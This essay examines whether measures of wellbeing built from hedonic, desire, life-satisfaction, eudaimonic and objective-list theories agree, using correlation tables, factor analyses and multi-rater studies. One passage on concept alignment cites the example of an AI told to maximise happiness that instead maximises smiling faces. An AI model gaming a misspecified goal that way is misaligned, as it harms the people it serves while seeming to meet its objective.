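# Do different measures of human wellbeing agree, across methods and cultures?

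## What wellbeing measures measure, and what their agreement might show

Wellbeing, or welfare, is what is good for a person for that person's own sake. Psychologists, economists and statistical offices measure it, mostly by asking people about their lives, but they base their questions on different ideas of what it is. A person can be doing well according to one of these ideas and badly according to another. An imaginary monk, Brother Tomas, rises at three, eats little, sleeps badly and has worried for years that he does not pray well enough. An interviewer asks him the main question from *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), a set of model questions that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, offers to statistical offices: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" He answers 9 out of 10, because he chose this life and would choose it again.

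The interviewer then asks Tomas how he felt yesterday. The OECD lists four pleasant items (happy, calm, joyful, and whether he smiled or laughed a lot) and five unpleasant ones (worried, sad, angry, tired, stressed), each rated from 0 to 10. Tomas averages 2 on the pleasant items and 6 on the unpleasant ones, so his affect balance, the pleasant average minus the unpleasant one, is −4. One day proves little about one person, which is why the OECD keeps these questions for surveys of at least 2,000 people. This example therefore assumes that all his days are like this one.

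Tomas would rank among the best-off people in the country if an office looked only at life satisfaction, but near the bottom if it looked only at feelings. *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being* (Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2021) gives similar examples: a monk who flagellates himself and is content, a sitcom enthusiast with plenty of pleasure and few friends, and a creative genius whom everybody loves but who thinks she has fallen short.

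How much the choice of measure matters depends on how many such people there are. If they are rare, a ministry can use whichever question is cheapest, and what researchers learn with one measure will mostly hold for the others. If they are common, the choice of questionnaire determines whose lives count as going badly, and a ministry that switched from measuring satisfaction to measuring feeling would send its money to different people.

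### Five ideas of wellbeing and the questions that came from them

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Ryan and Deci (2001), in *On Happiness and Human Potentials*, trace the view to the Greek philosopher Aristippus and later to Jeremy Bentham, and place most modern research on happiness in the same tradition. The natural way to measure wellbeing on this view is to record people's feelings close to the moment they have them. In some time-use surveys, people keep a diary of their day and rate each activity from −3 to +3 in answer to the question "Was this moment pleasant or unpleasant?"

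The standard objection to equating wellbeing with pleasure is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences she liked for the rest of her life without her knowing that they were false. Many people say they would not plug in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* treats this reluctance as one motive for desire theories, on which a person does well when she gets what she wants. Someone on the machine who wants to write a great novel never writes one, even if she believes she has. Economists turned to desires for a more practical reason. They could not observe pleasure directly and found it hard to compare, but they could see choices, so they began to infer what people want from what they choose, often using money as the measure.

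Direct questions about desire are rarer. Margolis and colleagues asked respondents, "What are the 6 most important things you want in life?" and then had them rate how far they were fulfilling each desire. The ratings measure how far people believe their desires are fulfilled, whereas in the philosophical theory, as *The Elements of Well-Being* describes it, fulfilment counts whether or not the person knows of it. Desire theories also have trouble with an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which an orphan has trained for the monastery since childhood. He turns down work outside as a cook or a gardener because he has no conception of either, yet he might still have been better off outside.

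Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of how their life is going. Tomas was answering a life satisfaction question when he gave a 9. Social scientists use this measure constantly. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries collected it in nationally representative surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). Psychologists commonly combine it with pleasant and unpleasant feeling and call the combination "subjective wellbeing". Philosophers barely discuss life satisfaction as a theory of wellbeing, according to the working paper *Life satisfaction theories*, which argues that it amounts to a desire theory about one's life as a whole.

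Other psychologists drew on Aristotle, who thought pleasure was a vulgar ideal. Eudaimonic wellbeing is living and functioning well, as shown by purpose, growth, close relationships and developed abilities. Carol Ryff's Psychological Well-Being Scale measures six aspects of this: autonomy, personal growth, self-acceptance, purpose, mastery of one's surroundings and good relations with others. One item is "For me, life has been a continuous process of learning, changing and growth."

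Ryan and Deci describe a sharp exchange over this approach. Ryff and Burton Singer argued that subjective wellbeing is often a fallible sign of healthy living. Ed Diener and colleagues replied that eudaimonic criteria let experts define wellbeing, while satisfaction questions let people tell researchers what makes their own lives good. The reply has some force, because experts choose what Ryff's scale covers, though respondents still rate themselves on it.

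Finally, some philosophers list goods, such as knowledge, friendship and health, that they think make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. Eudaimonic theories often give a list of this kind and justify it by appeal to human nature. Critics call the approach elitist, and some defenders reply that an elitist theory can still be true.

The OECD's Well-being Framework takes a similar approach in official statistics, placing income, health, skills, safety, environmental quality and social connections beside people's own assessments. The capability approach counts real opportunities to do or be something one has reason to value, whether or not one takes them. Margolis and colleagues wanted a non-Aristotelian list, so they used the Rich and Sexy Well-Being scale, which covers wealth, looks, sex and status. Although these goods may be objective, the scale measures them by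 self-report, with items such as "When I'm in the room, people listen to me."

### How to tell whether two measures agree

The main tool is the correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At +1, a person's score on one measure determines their score on the other. At 0, high scores on one measure don't tend to go with either high or low scores on the other. The example below uses five invented people and Tomas.

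| Person | Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | Affect balance (−10 to +10) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | −1 |
| Ben | 5 | 2 |
| Chloe | 6 | 1 |
| Dev | 7 | 4 |
| Eve | 9 | 4 |
| Tomas | 9 | −4 |

Without Tomas, the correlation between the two measures is 0.90. To calculate it, we multiply each remaining person's distance from the group's average on one measure by their distance on the other. These five products add up to 17, which we divide by about 19, the largest total possible for scores with this much spread. Including Tomas lowers the correlation to 0.06.

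In a survey of thousands, a single monk like Tomas would have almost no effect on the correlation. But if one adult in six were like him, and the rest like the other five, the correlation would be 0.06 however many people took part. A high correlation therefore rules out having that many people like Tomas, though it still allows a good deal of milder disagreement. When two measures correlate at 0.8 and scores follow a bell curve, about one person in five is above average on one and below average on the other, though most of these people are close to average on both.

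Some disagreement is random error, as when people misread a question, or answer 6 on Monday and 7 on Thursday though nothing has changed. A scale's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that does not come from such error. One way to estimate it is to ask the same people twice. Margolis and colleagues gave their desire questions to 252 people online, and 188 of them answered again two weeks later. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.78. The consistency of people's answers across the six ratings within one sitting was 0.85.

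Noise in either scale pulls the correlation between them towards zero. Researchers therefore often report a corrected correlation, which is the observed one divided by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two scales correlate at 0.60 and each has a reliability of 0.80, the corrected correlation is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75. If the observed correlation were 0.80, the corrected one would be 1, and noise alone would explain why the scales didn't correlate perfectly.

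The correction deals only with random error. Tomas may give high marks to everything, or dislike complaining to strangers, and either habit would raise all his scores. Across many respondents, such habits make the scales agree more closely than the parts of life they measure. Agreement that arises because two measures use the same method, such as the same person filling in both, is called shared-method error.

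When researchers have answers to many questions, they look for factors, which are unobserved dimensions inferred from how the answers vary together. A question "loads" on a factor to the extent that its answers follow it. If people who report purpose also tend to report satisfaction, good moods and close friends, a single general factor, on which all the measures load, may account for most of the pattern. Finding a general factor does not show what produced it, which could be one underlying condition, several separate goods that tend to bring one another about, or a habit of cheerful answering.

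Psychologists also judge scales by their convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity is agreement between measures designed to capture the same thing, such as two life satisfaction questionnaires. Discriminant validity is separation between measures designed to capture different things. For example, scores on a life satisfaction scale should not correlate too strongly with scores on a sociability scale.

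It is unclear whether measures of satisfaction, feeling and flourishing should correlate highly. Researchers who see them as competing measures of wellbeing will welcome a high correlation as convergent validity, but those who built a eudaimonic scale to capture what satisfaction measures miss must take it as a lack of discriminant validity. Margolis and colleagues offer a workable test. If two types of wellbeing are the same for research purposes, their corrected correlation should be close to 1. But this test can mislead when the scales have similar wording. The researchers point out that Ryff's scale includes the phrase "I am pleased with how things have turned out", which could appear in any life satisfaction questionnaire, so some of the agreement between the two comes from similar wording.

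### From agreement to a concept that others would share

Suppose the measures do agree. That would be surprising, given how differently hedonists and Aristotelians think, and it invites an argument about more than questionnaires. The argument concerns learners, meaning any systems, human or artificial, that form concepts from data. It has four premises:

1. Measures built from different ideas of wellbeing agree.
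2. The best explanation of their agreement is a structure in people's lives, and not a shared method, language or culture.
3. Other learners could detect that structure and would gain by representing it.
4. The concept they formed would have the same boundaries as ours.

The conclusion is that wellbeing is a concept at which other observers would also arrive.

The strength of the first premise depends on how much agreement it requires. A weak positive correlation between all the measures would show that they are related, but it is far too weak to show that they measure the same thing. The premise also has to hold across methods and countries, not just within one questionnaire.

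Bishop defends a view similar to the second premise in *The Network Theory of Well-Being*. On this view, a person is doing well when her feelings, attitudes, behaviour, traits and dealings with the world form a network that keeps itself going. For instance, success at work lifts her mood, and the better mood helps her at work. If lives have this shape, a question about any part of the network will also provide information about the rest, and scores on measures based on different theories will correlate.

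Reviewing Bishop's later book *The Good Life* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Daniel Haybron argues that identifying wellbeing with a network is easiest to defend for the best and worst lives. A middling life may contain only fragments of a network, as when a career flourishes while the family suffers from neglect. The more lives are like that, the less reason there is to identify wellbeing with the network. Haybron thinks, however, that the evidence rules out extreme fragmentation.

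The third premise contains two claims, that the structure is clear in a learner's data and that the learner has a use for it. The first could be true without the second. The obvious use is prediction. The OECD notes that job dissatisfaction predicts quitting and marital dissatisfaction predicts divorce, so a learner that had to forecast either would have some reason to track how people think their lives are going.

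In the fourth premise, a concept's boundaries determine which cases it covers. Two observers could notice the same cluster of satisfaction, good feeling and purpose and still disagree about whether Tomas, who has two of the three, is doing well. Haybron raises a related worry about Bishop's method. Bishop argues that the network theory beats its rivals because it best explains psychologists' findings, but it is unclear why anyone should want for their children whatever best explains those findings. A learner might likewise identify the cluster without recognizing what makes it worth wanting.

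The premise also leaves open why learners would draw the same line. They might do so because of how the world is structured, which would make wellbeing a natural abstraction. Or they might do so only because they face similar data and pressures, which would make it a convergent abstraction that could disappear when the data or pressures change.

The answer matters to AI researchers because a system that cares about people's wellbeing must have a concept of it. Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that what an agent can value depends on the concepts it has. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) retells the standard example of a concept with the wrong boundaries, in which an AI told to maximise human happiness notices that happy people smile and starts maximising the number of smiling faces.

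## Life satisfaction, feeling and flourishing: one thing or several?

To test whether measures built from different ideas of wellbeing agree, psychologists have mostly given the same people several questionnaires in one sitting. Some report that questionnaires from rival theories correlate at 0.98 after correction for random error, and conclude that the theories describe one thing. Others report corrected correlations between 0.50 and 0.79, and conclude that the theories describe several. Most of the difference between these results comes from which scales the researchers chose and how they analysed the answers.

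### How the main scales work

The standard measure of life satisfaction draws a little on other theories of wellbeing. People who take the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, rate how far they agree with five statements. One is "I am satisfied with life". Another, "So far I have gotten the important things I want in life", would fit just as well in a questionnaire about desires, and a third is about whether the conditions of one's life are excellent. Bjørndal, Nes and colleagues (2023) used all five in a survey of 17,417 Norwegian adults, reported in *The structure of well-being*.

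Affect scales list feelings, and people rate how much or how often they have each one. The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule lists ten pleasant and ten unpleasant emotions (Scalas, 2023), and researchers usually score the two sets separately. They do so because of early work by Norman Bradburn, who proposed in 1969 that happiness results from the balance between pleasant and unpleasant feeling, and treated these as two quantities, each of which could be high or low. Later work confirmed that they are partly separate, though some researchers traced part of the separation to faults in measurement.

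In *Measuring well-being* (Goodman, Disabato and colleagues, 2017), positive and negative emotions correlated at −0.64, or about −0.77 when corrected for the reported reliabilities. People who often feel good tend to feel bad less often, but there are many exceptions. Someone who rates her pleasant feelings at 8 and her unpleasant ones at 6 has the same affect balance (pleasant minus unpleasant) as someone who rates them at 3 and 1, though their days feel very different. Diener's model of subjective wellbeing therefore treats life satisfaction, frequent pleasant feeling and infrequent unpleasant feeling as three separate parts. Lucas, Diener and Suh (1996), in *Discriminant validity of well-being measures*, found that they could distinguish life satisfaction from both kinds of feeling.

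Ryff's Psychological Well-Being Scale produces six scores, one for each of the aspects listed earlier. A common short version has 18 statements, which people rate on a six-point scale from disagreement to agreement. In Ryff's terms, "environmental mastery" means feeling able to handle the demands of everyday life, and "autonomy" means relying on one's own judgement when others disapprove.

Martin Seligman's 2011 PERMA model divides wellbeing into five parts: positive emotions, engagement (being absorbed in what one does), relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The usual questionnaire has three questions on each. Seligman wanted to combine feeling and flourishing in one model. Goodman and colleagues object that nobody has explained why it should have these five parts. They cite a review that found 196 components of wellbeing across 99 questionnaires, and calculate that there are about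 2.3 billion ways to pick five of them.

### Evidence for a single construct

Disabato, Goodman and Kashdan (2015), in *Different Types of Well-Being?*, compared hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing in an international sample of 7,617 people. Longo, Coyne and colleagues (2016), in *Support for a general factor of well-being*, report that the two correlated at 0.96, and Goodman and colleagues report that the correlation was above 0.90 in each of seven world regions. These correlations don't establish whether a scale means the same thing in each region. In this literature "hedonic" usually covers life satisfaction as well as feeling, so the 0.96 is not a correlation between pleasure alone and flourishing.

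It is also a latent correlation, which is a correlation between unobserved factors. Psychologists assume that the hedonic measures all reflect one such factor, and estimate it from what the measures have in common. They do the same for the eudaimonic measures and then correlate the two factors. Random error in one scale is unrelated to the other scales, so the factors exclude it and the correlation needs no further correction for it.

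Goodman and colleagues applied this method to subjective wellbeing and PERMA, with 517 American adults recruited online. They measured subjective wellbeing with the Satisfaction With Life Scale, one question about happiness and three about unpleasant emotions, and they measured PERMA with its five scores. The two factors correlated at 0.98.

Both sides ask about good feelings, which could inflate the correlation between them. The happiness question and PERMA's positive emotions score correlated at 0.87, nearly as high as two versions of the same scale might. The researchers allowed for this overlap in their main model and also tested two alternatives. Moving positive emotions to the subjective side lowered the correlation between the factors to 0.94, and dropping both measures gave 0.95. The shared questions about good feelings therefore explain little of the result.

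They also checked whether the two factors correlated differently with 24 character strengths, such as gratitude, bravery and curiosity. The correlations differed by 0.02 on average. The largest difference was 0.07, for self-regulation, which correlated at 0.08 with subjective wellbeing and 0.15 with PERMA. Two factors that correlate at 0.98 can never differ by more than 0.20 in their correlations with a third variable, so small differences were guaranteed and this check adds less than it seems to.

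A more direct test for people like Brother Tomas comes from another analysis, in which the researchers grouped respondents with similar patterns of scores. If many people combined high satisfaction with bad moods, as Brother Tomas does, they should have formed their own group. Instead there were three groups, low (29% of people), medium (51%) and high (20%), which ranked in the same order on all seven measures in the analysis. This is evidence against one adult in six being like Tomas, though the analysis could easily have missed a smaller number. Milder mismatches must have been common, because satisfaction and negative emotions correlated at only −0.53.

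The Norwegian study reached a similar result with fewer assumptions. Bjørndal and colleagues took 37 questions from several scales and derived six factors from the answers: life satisfaction, enthusiasm for one's activities, a sense of control, coping well, good relationships and freedom from negative feeling. All six loaded on a single higher-order factor, and the same model fitted a new sample of 2,125 people. They call the higher-order factor "h", for happiness, and compare it to "p", a general factor in research on mental disorders.

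In *The hierarchical framework of wellbeing (HiFWB)*, Disabato, Goodman and Kashdan (2025) put the same "h" at the top of a four-level hierarchy, but they do not think it makes the lower levels redundant. They compare wellbeing to conscientiousness, which psychologists treat as one trait although its components often correlate only moderately. Among the components of wellbeing, positive feeling and meaning in life typically correlate at 0.38 to 0.54. Their claim is weaker than the claim that all wellbeing measures measure the same thing, and much easier to defend.

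### Evidence for several

Margolis and colleagues thought earlier comparisons had matched the philosophers' theories poorly and had left out desire fulfilment and goods such as wealth. They recruited three online samples of 504, 303 and 406 people, mostly in Britain and the United States, and measured each type of wellbeing with its own scale. For hedonic wellbeing, people rated how much they typically felt each of 12 emotions. For eudaimonia, they answered a five-item scale the researchers had written after reading recent philosophy.

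Their scales differed in reliability, so they corrected all the correlations with the formula given earlier before comparing them. In the sample of 504, the scales for hedonic wellbeing and life satisfaction each had a reliability of 0.93. An observed correlation of 0.73 between them would become 0.73 / √(0.93 × 0.93), or about 0.78. The eudaimonia scale had a reliability of only 0.77, so the correction raises its correlations more. An observed correlation of 0.61 with life satisfaction would rise to 0.72. Without the correction, eudaimonia would look more distinct than it is because its scale is short and noisy.

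Margolis and colleagues then pooled the corrected correlations across the samples:

| | Hedonic wellbeing | Life satisfaction | Desire fulfilment | Eudaimonia | Rich and Sexy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic wellbeing | 1 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.79 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Desire fulfilment | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Eudaimonia | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.56 |
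| Rich and Sexy | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 1 |

These correlations are all high by the standards of psychology, but none is close to 1. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.62 between hedonic wellbeing and eudaimonia means that nearly three people in ten would be above average on one and below average on the other, even with perfectly reliable scales. I would not have guessed that wealth, looks, sex and status correlate with flourishing as strongly as 0.56.

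Margolis and colleagues expected it to surprise people with high-brow views of the good life too. They suggest that such goods may matter more to happiness than those people think.

To see whether one factor could account for the table, the researchers calculated its eigenvalues, which show how much of the total variation each successive factor covers. The eigenvalues of five measures add up to 5, and the first would be 1 if the measures were unrelated and 5 if they were identical. The values were 3.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, so the first factor covers about 72% of the variation. When the researchers analysed the 45 individual questions instead, the first factor covered only about a third. Single questions are noisier than whole scales, which explains some of the drop, but the questions also fell into sensible clusters, such as life satisfaction, negative feeling, wealth and beauty.

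Margolis and colleagues accept that there is a general factor but still argue for distinguishing types of wellbeing, because the types correlate differently with other variables. Open-mindedness correlates at 0.45 with eudaimonia but at 0.12 with hedonic wellbeing and 0.07 with life satisfaction. Narcissism correlates at 0.23 with the Rich and Sexy scale and −0.17 with hedonic wellbeing. A programme that made people more open-minded might therefore show a clear benefit on a measure of eudaimonia but almost none on a measure of life satisfaction.

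Some of these differences come from the content of the scales. One eudaimonia item covers whether people have realised their creative, artistic, intellectual or athletic potential, and the open-mindedness questionnaire has a section on creative imagination, so the two measures partly overlap. Narcissists may also just overrate their looks. But the theories disagree about whether creative achievement belongs in a measure of wellbeing, so a researcher who removed it to make the correlates match would be taking a side in that disagreement.

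A dispute in genomics turns on whether hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing can be measured separately. *Psychological Well-Being and the Human Conserved Transcriptional Response to Adversity* reports that people with higher eudaimonic scores showed less of a pattern of gene activity associated with adversity, while hedonic scores had no independent association with it. *More Questions than Answers*, a critical reanalysis of related studies, found little support for separate hedonic and eudaimonic factors in a questionnaire used in this research. If the questionnaire does not separate the two, results based on it cannot show that the gene activity is related to only one of them.

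### How similar answers lead to opposite verdicts

How closely eudaimonic wellbeing correlates with life satisfaction and hedonic wellbeing depends heavily on the eudaimonic scale used. Margolis and colleagues also gave two of their samples Ryff's scale, which correlated at 0.85 with life satisfaction and 0.76 with hedonic wellbeing. The correlations for their own eudaimonia scale were 0.72 and 0.62. They point to the overlap already mentioned between Ryff's scale and life satisfaction questionnaires, and to its items about mood, such as "The demands of everyday life often get me down." Defenders of Ryff could reply that coping with everyday demands is part of functioning well.

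How closely hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing correlate also depends on whether researchers ask people how their lives are going or what they are aiming for. Mise and Busseri asked 325 young Canadians both kinds of question. The two scores correlated most strongly for experiences of wellbeing and least for motives for activities. People who pursue pleasure and people who pursue growth may differ more than their reported wellbeing suggests.

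The larger reason for the disagreement is statistical. The average correlation was 0.61, ignoring signs, among the eight measures in Goodman and colleagues' study, and about 0.65, after correction, in Margolis and colleagues' table. Despite these similar averages, Goodman and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98, while Margolis and colleagues report none above 0.79 among their five types of wellbeing.

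For example, suppose that eight measures all correlate with one another at 0.6, whichever theory they come from. In a two-factor model, the correlation between two measures from the same theory is the product of their loadings on that theory's factor, so loadings of about 0.775 would give 0.6. For measures from different theories, that product is also multiplied by the correlation between the factors. The result still has to be 0.6, so the factors must correlate at 1.

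The model sets aside whatever is peculiar to each of the eight measures, along with random error, so it doesn't make the measures themselves any more interchangeable. If life satisfaction captures something that happiness and negative emotion miss, the subjective wellbeing factor leaves it out. Margolis and colleagues correct only for random error, so whatever is peculiar to life satisfaction still counts as part of it. The 0.98 is good evidence that Diener's and Seligman's packages share a common core, but it is no evidence that satisfaction and meaning are the same.

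Goodman and colleagues' main model also lets each measure load on only one factor. If self-acceptance, for example, is related to both satisfaction and personal growth, such a model can account for the link across factors only by raising the correlation between them. Exploratory models let every measure load on every factor. Disabato and colleagues report in their 2025 review that Mohsen Joshanloo used these models and found subjective, psychological and social wellbeing factors that correlated at between 0.30 and 0.60. But the factors no longer matched the theories, because self-acceptance and environmental mastery, both from Ryff's list, loaded mainly on subjective wellbeing.

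Goodman and colleagues also ran exploratory models, which produced two factors correlated at about 0.85. Satisfaction, feelings and relationships formed one factor, and engagement, meaning and accomplishment formed the other. Again, neither was a factor that a theorist would have predicted. In these models, wellbeing has more than one factor, but the factors don't quite match the things that hedonists and Aristotelians disagree about.

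Response formats can also create or hide a division. Longo and colleagues analysed ten questions that 41,461 people had answered in the European Social Survey, and found a correlation of 0.76 between two factors, one closer to feeling and the other to functioning. But the questions used several rating scales, some of which ran in opposite directions. When the researchers asked 507 Americans similar questions using a single rating scale, the correlation rose to 0.97. They conclude that the mixed formats produced the split. That is plausible, but a single format also makes it easier for people to tick the same part of the scale for every question, which would raise the correlation. Goodman and colleagues also used a single format.

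Margolis and colleagues suggest reconciling the findings with a bifactor model, in which each question loads on a general factor and on a specific factor for its own type of wellbeing. The general factor explains why all the measures correlate, and the specific factors explain why open-mindedness correlates much more strongly with eudaimonia than with pleasure. Several studies reviewed by Disabato and colleagues found that the general factor dominates in such models. On this evidence, the first premise holds only in the sense that the measures have a large common component, not in the sense that one can replace another.

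### What could produce a general factor

The most natural explanation is a common cause, such as a cheerful temperament that raises satisfaction, mood and purpose together. Using data from 1,987 Norwegian twins, Bjørndal and colleagues estimated that genetic differences account for 26% to 40% of the variation in the wellbeing factors, with the highest figure for the general factor. These estimates fit that explanation, but a heritable general factor need not be a single thing inside a person. Genes could also influence how favourably people answer questionnaires, or affect one aspect of wellbeing that then improves the others.

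If goods cause one another, as in Bishop's network theory, they would produce a general factor even without a common cause. Suppose that mood, friendships and sense of purpose are unrelated at first and vary equally between people. Each year, a person's level of each good becomes 80% of what it was plus 10% of the level of each of the other two. Each pair of goods then correlates at 0.26 after one year, 0.51 after two and 0.71 after three. A factor analysis in the third year would find one strong general factor, even though no outside cause acts on all three goods. In this example the correlations would keep rising towards 1, but in real life events such as bereavements, promotions and illnesses would keep them from getting there.

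Maddux writes in *Are There Different Types of Subjective Well-Being?* that researchers do not know whether people come to feel good by developing their talents and helping others, or whether people who feel good by nature are more inclined to do those things. A correlation of 0.96 at one point in time is compatible with either explanation.

The three parts of subjective wellbeing raise the same problem. In *Evaluating the Structure of Subjective Well-Being*, Busseri (2024) compares a model in which satisfaction and both kinds of feeling reflect one underlying factor with a model in which feelings are inputs to satisfaction. He applied both to surveys that followed people in the United States, Germany and Australia for up to two decades. Repeated surveys separate lasting differences between people from changes within one person's life. For example, a common cause would explain well why someone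 is happier than her neighbour in every year of the survey, but her satisfaction may still not rise in the years when her mood improves.

Schimmack (2022), in *Beyond Hedonism*, also treats feelings as information that people use when they judge their lives. He estimates that affect balance accounts for about half of the variation in life satisfaction. In data from an international survey of students, he found that satisfaction with particular areas of life and a general disposition to report being satisfied also predicted life satisfaction.

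That disposition points to shared-method error as an explanation, with some people answering every question favourably. This would be much less interesting for a theory of wellbeing. Margolis and colleagues raise the possibility for the Rich and Sexy scale, since an upbeat person may rate both her looks and her mood generously.

They also measured one form of favourable answering, using a questionnaire with statements such as "I always know why I like things" to detect people who present themselves in too good a light. Scores on it had corrected correlations of 0.49 with hedonic wellbeing, 0.48 with eudaimonia and 0.42 with life satisfaction. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that, among people equally inclined to flatter themselves, the correlation between hedonic wellbeing and eudaimonia would fall from 0.62 to 0.50, and that between hedonic wellbeing and life satisfaction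 from 0.79 to 0.74.

So this habit could account for some of the agreement, but not most of it. The calculation may remove too much, because people whose lives are going well may have good reason to be confident in their judgements. It may also remove too little, because someone who sincerely sees everything in her life in a good light, without wanting to impress anyone, could score low on the self-flattery questionnaire and high on every measure of wellbeing.

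## Checking self-reports against other evidence

Most researchers who compare wellbeing scales, including Goodman and colleagues and Margolis and colleagues, have each person fill in every questionnaire. The scales may agree because of how people's lives are structured, but the main alternative explanation is shared-method error, which comes from measuring everything the same way. Margolis and colleagues could adjust for one source of this error, people's habit of flattering themselves. To account for habits that nobody has thought to measure, researchers need information from other people or other methods.

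Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, explain how to use such information. They treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, so they ask researchers to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate all the scores. Suppose that 500 people rate their own life satisfaction and sense of purpose, and a friend of each person rates the same two things. The (invented) results could look like this:

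| | Satisfaction, own rating | Purpose, own rating | Satisfaction, friend's rating | Purpose, friend's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, own rating | (0.85) | | | |
| Purpose, own rating | 0.65 | (0.80) | | |
| Satisfaction, friend's rating | **0.50** | 0.25 | (0.85) | |
| Purpose, friend's rating | 0.25 | **0.45** | 0.60 | (0.80) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, and the bold ones show how closely two people agree about the same trait. The bold figures meet both requirements for convergence, because they are well above zero and higher than the two figures of 0.25, which link different traits rated by different people.

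Ideally, the bold figures would also be higher than 0.65 and 0.60, the correlations between different traits rated by the same person. They aren't, so in this example who does the rating matters more than which trait they rate. Campbell and Fiske thought this failure was probably typical of research on differences between people. They also wanted the traits to show the same pattern of correlations under every method, which takes at least three traits to check.

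The table also gives a better estimate of how closely satisfaction and purpose are related. Correcting the 0.65 for random error, as Margolis and colleagues do, gives 0.65 / √(0.85 × 0.80), or 0.79. The correlations of 0.25 involve two different raters, so one person's rating habits can't inflate them. Dividing 0.25 by √(0.50 × 0.45) corrects for how imperfectly each rater captures each trait, and gives 0.53. This estimate is correct if people and their friends make unrelated mistakes.

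Campbell and Fiske found that real tables were often much worse. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The children's ratings of different traits correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, enough for a strong general factor of good character. But their ratings of each trait correlated with its word-test score at only 0.10 to 0.16. The word test was unreliable, but correcting for that raises the highest of these correlations only to about 0.28.

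### Ratings by family and friends

People's ratings of their own wellbeing correlated at 0.42 on average with ratings by others who knew them, across 44 samples totaling 8,897 people. Agreement was highest for life satisfaction and happiness, lower for pleasant feelings and lowest for unpleasant feelings, perhaps because people hide their bad moods. It was also higher when researchers combined ratings from several informants or asked more than one question, so some of the disagreement was measurement error.

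A correlation of 0.42 between self-reports and friends' reports doesn't show how accurate either is. If their errors are unrelated, the correlation equals the product of each report's correlation with the truth. Both might be moderately accurate (0.65 × 0.65), or people might judge their own wellbeing well and their friends might judge it much less accurately (0.84 × 0.50). A visitor who watched Brother Tomas at prayer would probably miss his worrying, but that wouldn't make Tomas's own report less accurate.

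A third rater can help distinguish these cases. If a man's ratings correlate at 0.42 with his wife's and with his daughter's, but theirs correlate with each other at only 0.25, he is probably the best judge of the three. If all three pairs correlate at 0.42, he has no advantage.

Zou, Schimmack and Gere (2013), in *The Validity of Well-Being Measures*, applied this reasoning to 335 Toronto students and their parents. The three members of each family sat in separate rooms and rated themselves and each other on satisfaction with life as a whole, satisfaction with six areas of life such as work and friendships, and how often each person had pleasant and unpleasant feelings. The ratings covered the past six months. The researchers' model allowed for each rater's general bias towards favourable or unfavourable answers.

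Self-ratings were no more valid than ratings from a single relative. About a third of the variation in any one rater's score on a single measure was valid. Combining raters improved validity. An index of all the measures correlated with the underlying wellbeing factor at 0.62 using self-ratings alone, 0.77 using three informants, and 0.81 using all four raters.

However, the model counts only what different raters have in common as valid. If Tomas never mentions his worries to anyone, they count as error in his self-rating, even though he is right about them. This makes one third a poor estimate of how much people know about their own wellbeing. Zou and colleagues use this estimate to raise a published correlation between household income and life satisfaction from 0.32 to 0.56, which is too large a correction if people know things about themselves that their relatives don't.

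The informants weren't fully independent either. Mothers and fathers agreed with each other more than they agreed with the student about the same person. Zou and colleagues attributed this to biases that parents share, which make relatives look more accurate than they are. The researchers also told informants to answer from the other person's point of view, with statements such as "In most ways my father thinks that his life is close to his ideal." A daughter who has often heard her father complain can answer by repeating what he said, so her rating partly reflects his own self-report.

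More surprisingly, affect balance accounted for about 80% of the variation in the study's wellbeing factor, which consisted almost entirely of satisfaction. That implies a correlation of about 0.89, higher than the 0.79 between hedonic wellbeing and life satisfaction in Margolis and colleagues' table, even though Zou and colleagues had removed a bias that should inflate such correlations.

Replication Index's *Homo Hedonimus* (2022) attributes this to a second kind of systematic error, which works in the opposite direction. For example, a man may think only of his job when asked about his life as a whole. He makes the same mistake every time, so his answers are consistent and the usual correction for random error doesn't remove it. The mistake pulls his satisfaction score away from his mood score, and mistakes like it lower the correlation between the two measures. His wife and daughter are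 unlikely to make the same mistake about him, so a study that also collects their ratings of him can remove it.

Correlations between questionnaires completed by the same person may be too high or too low. The size of the adjustment also depends on the model, since Schimmack later estimated that affect balance accounts for only about half of the variation in life satisfaction. Zou and colleagues did not ask about purpose or growth, so their study supports a close link between satisfaction and feeling but does not test flourishing.

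It is also debatable whether a rosy outlook is an error. Campbell and Fiske noted that a response habit one tester wants to remove may be the trait another wants to measure. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and recommends analysing traits and methods in the same way, because differences between raters or occasions can be worth studying for their own sake. On a life satisfaction theory of wellbeing, sincerely seeing your life in a good light is a large part of doing well, so a researcher who subtracts it as bias has already rejected that theory.

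### Feelings recorded during the day

Researchers can also check a general report against experience sampling, in which a phone prompts the same person at many random moments to say how they feel. In *Longitudinal associations between well‐being, hair cortisol, and self‐reported health*, people rated the statement "In the moment I feel happy" from 1 to 5, six times on one day each month. The National Research Council's *Subjective Well-Being* (2013) reports that many regard momentary methods as the gold standard for recording experience.

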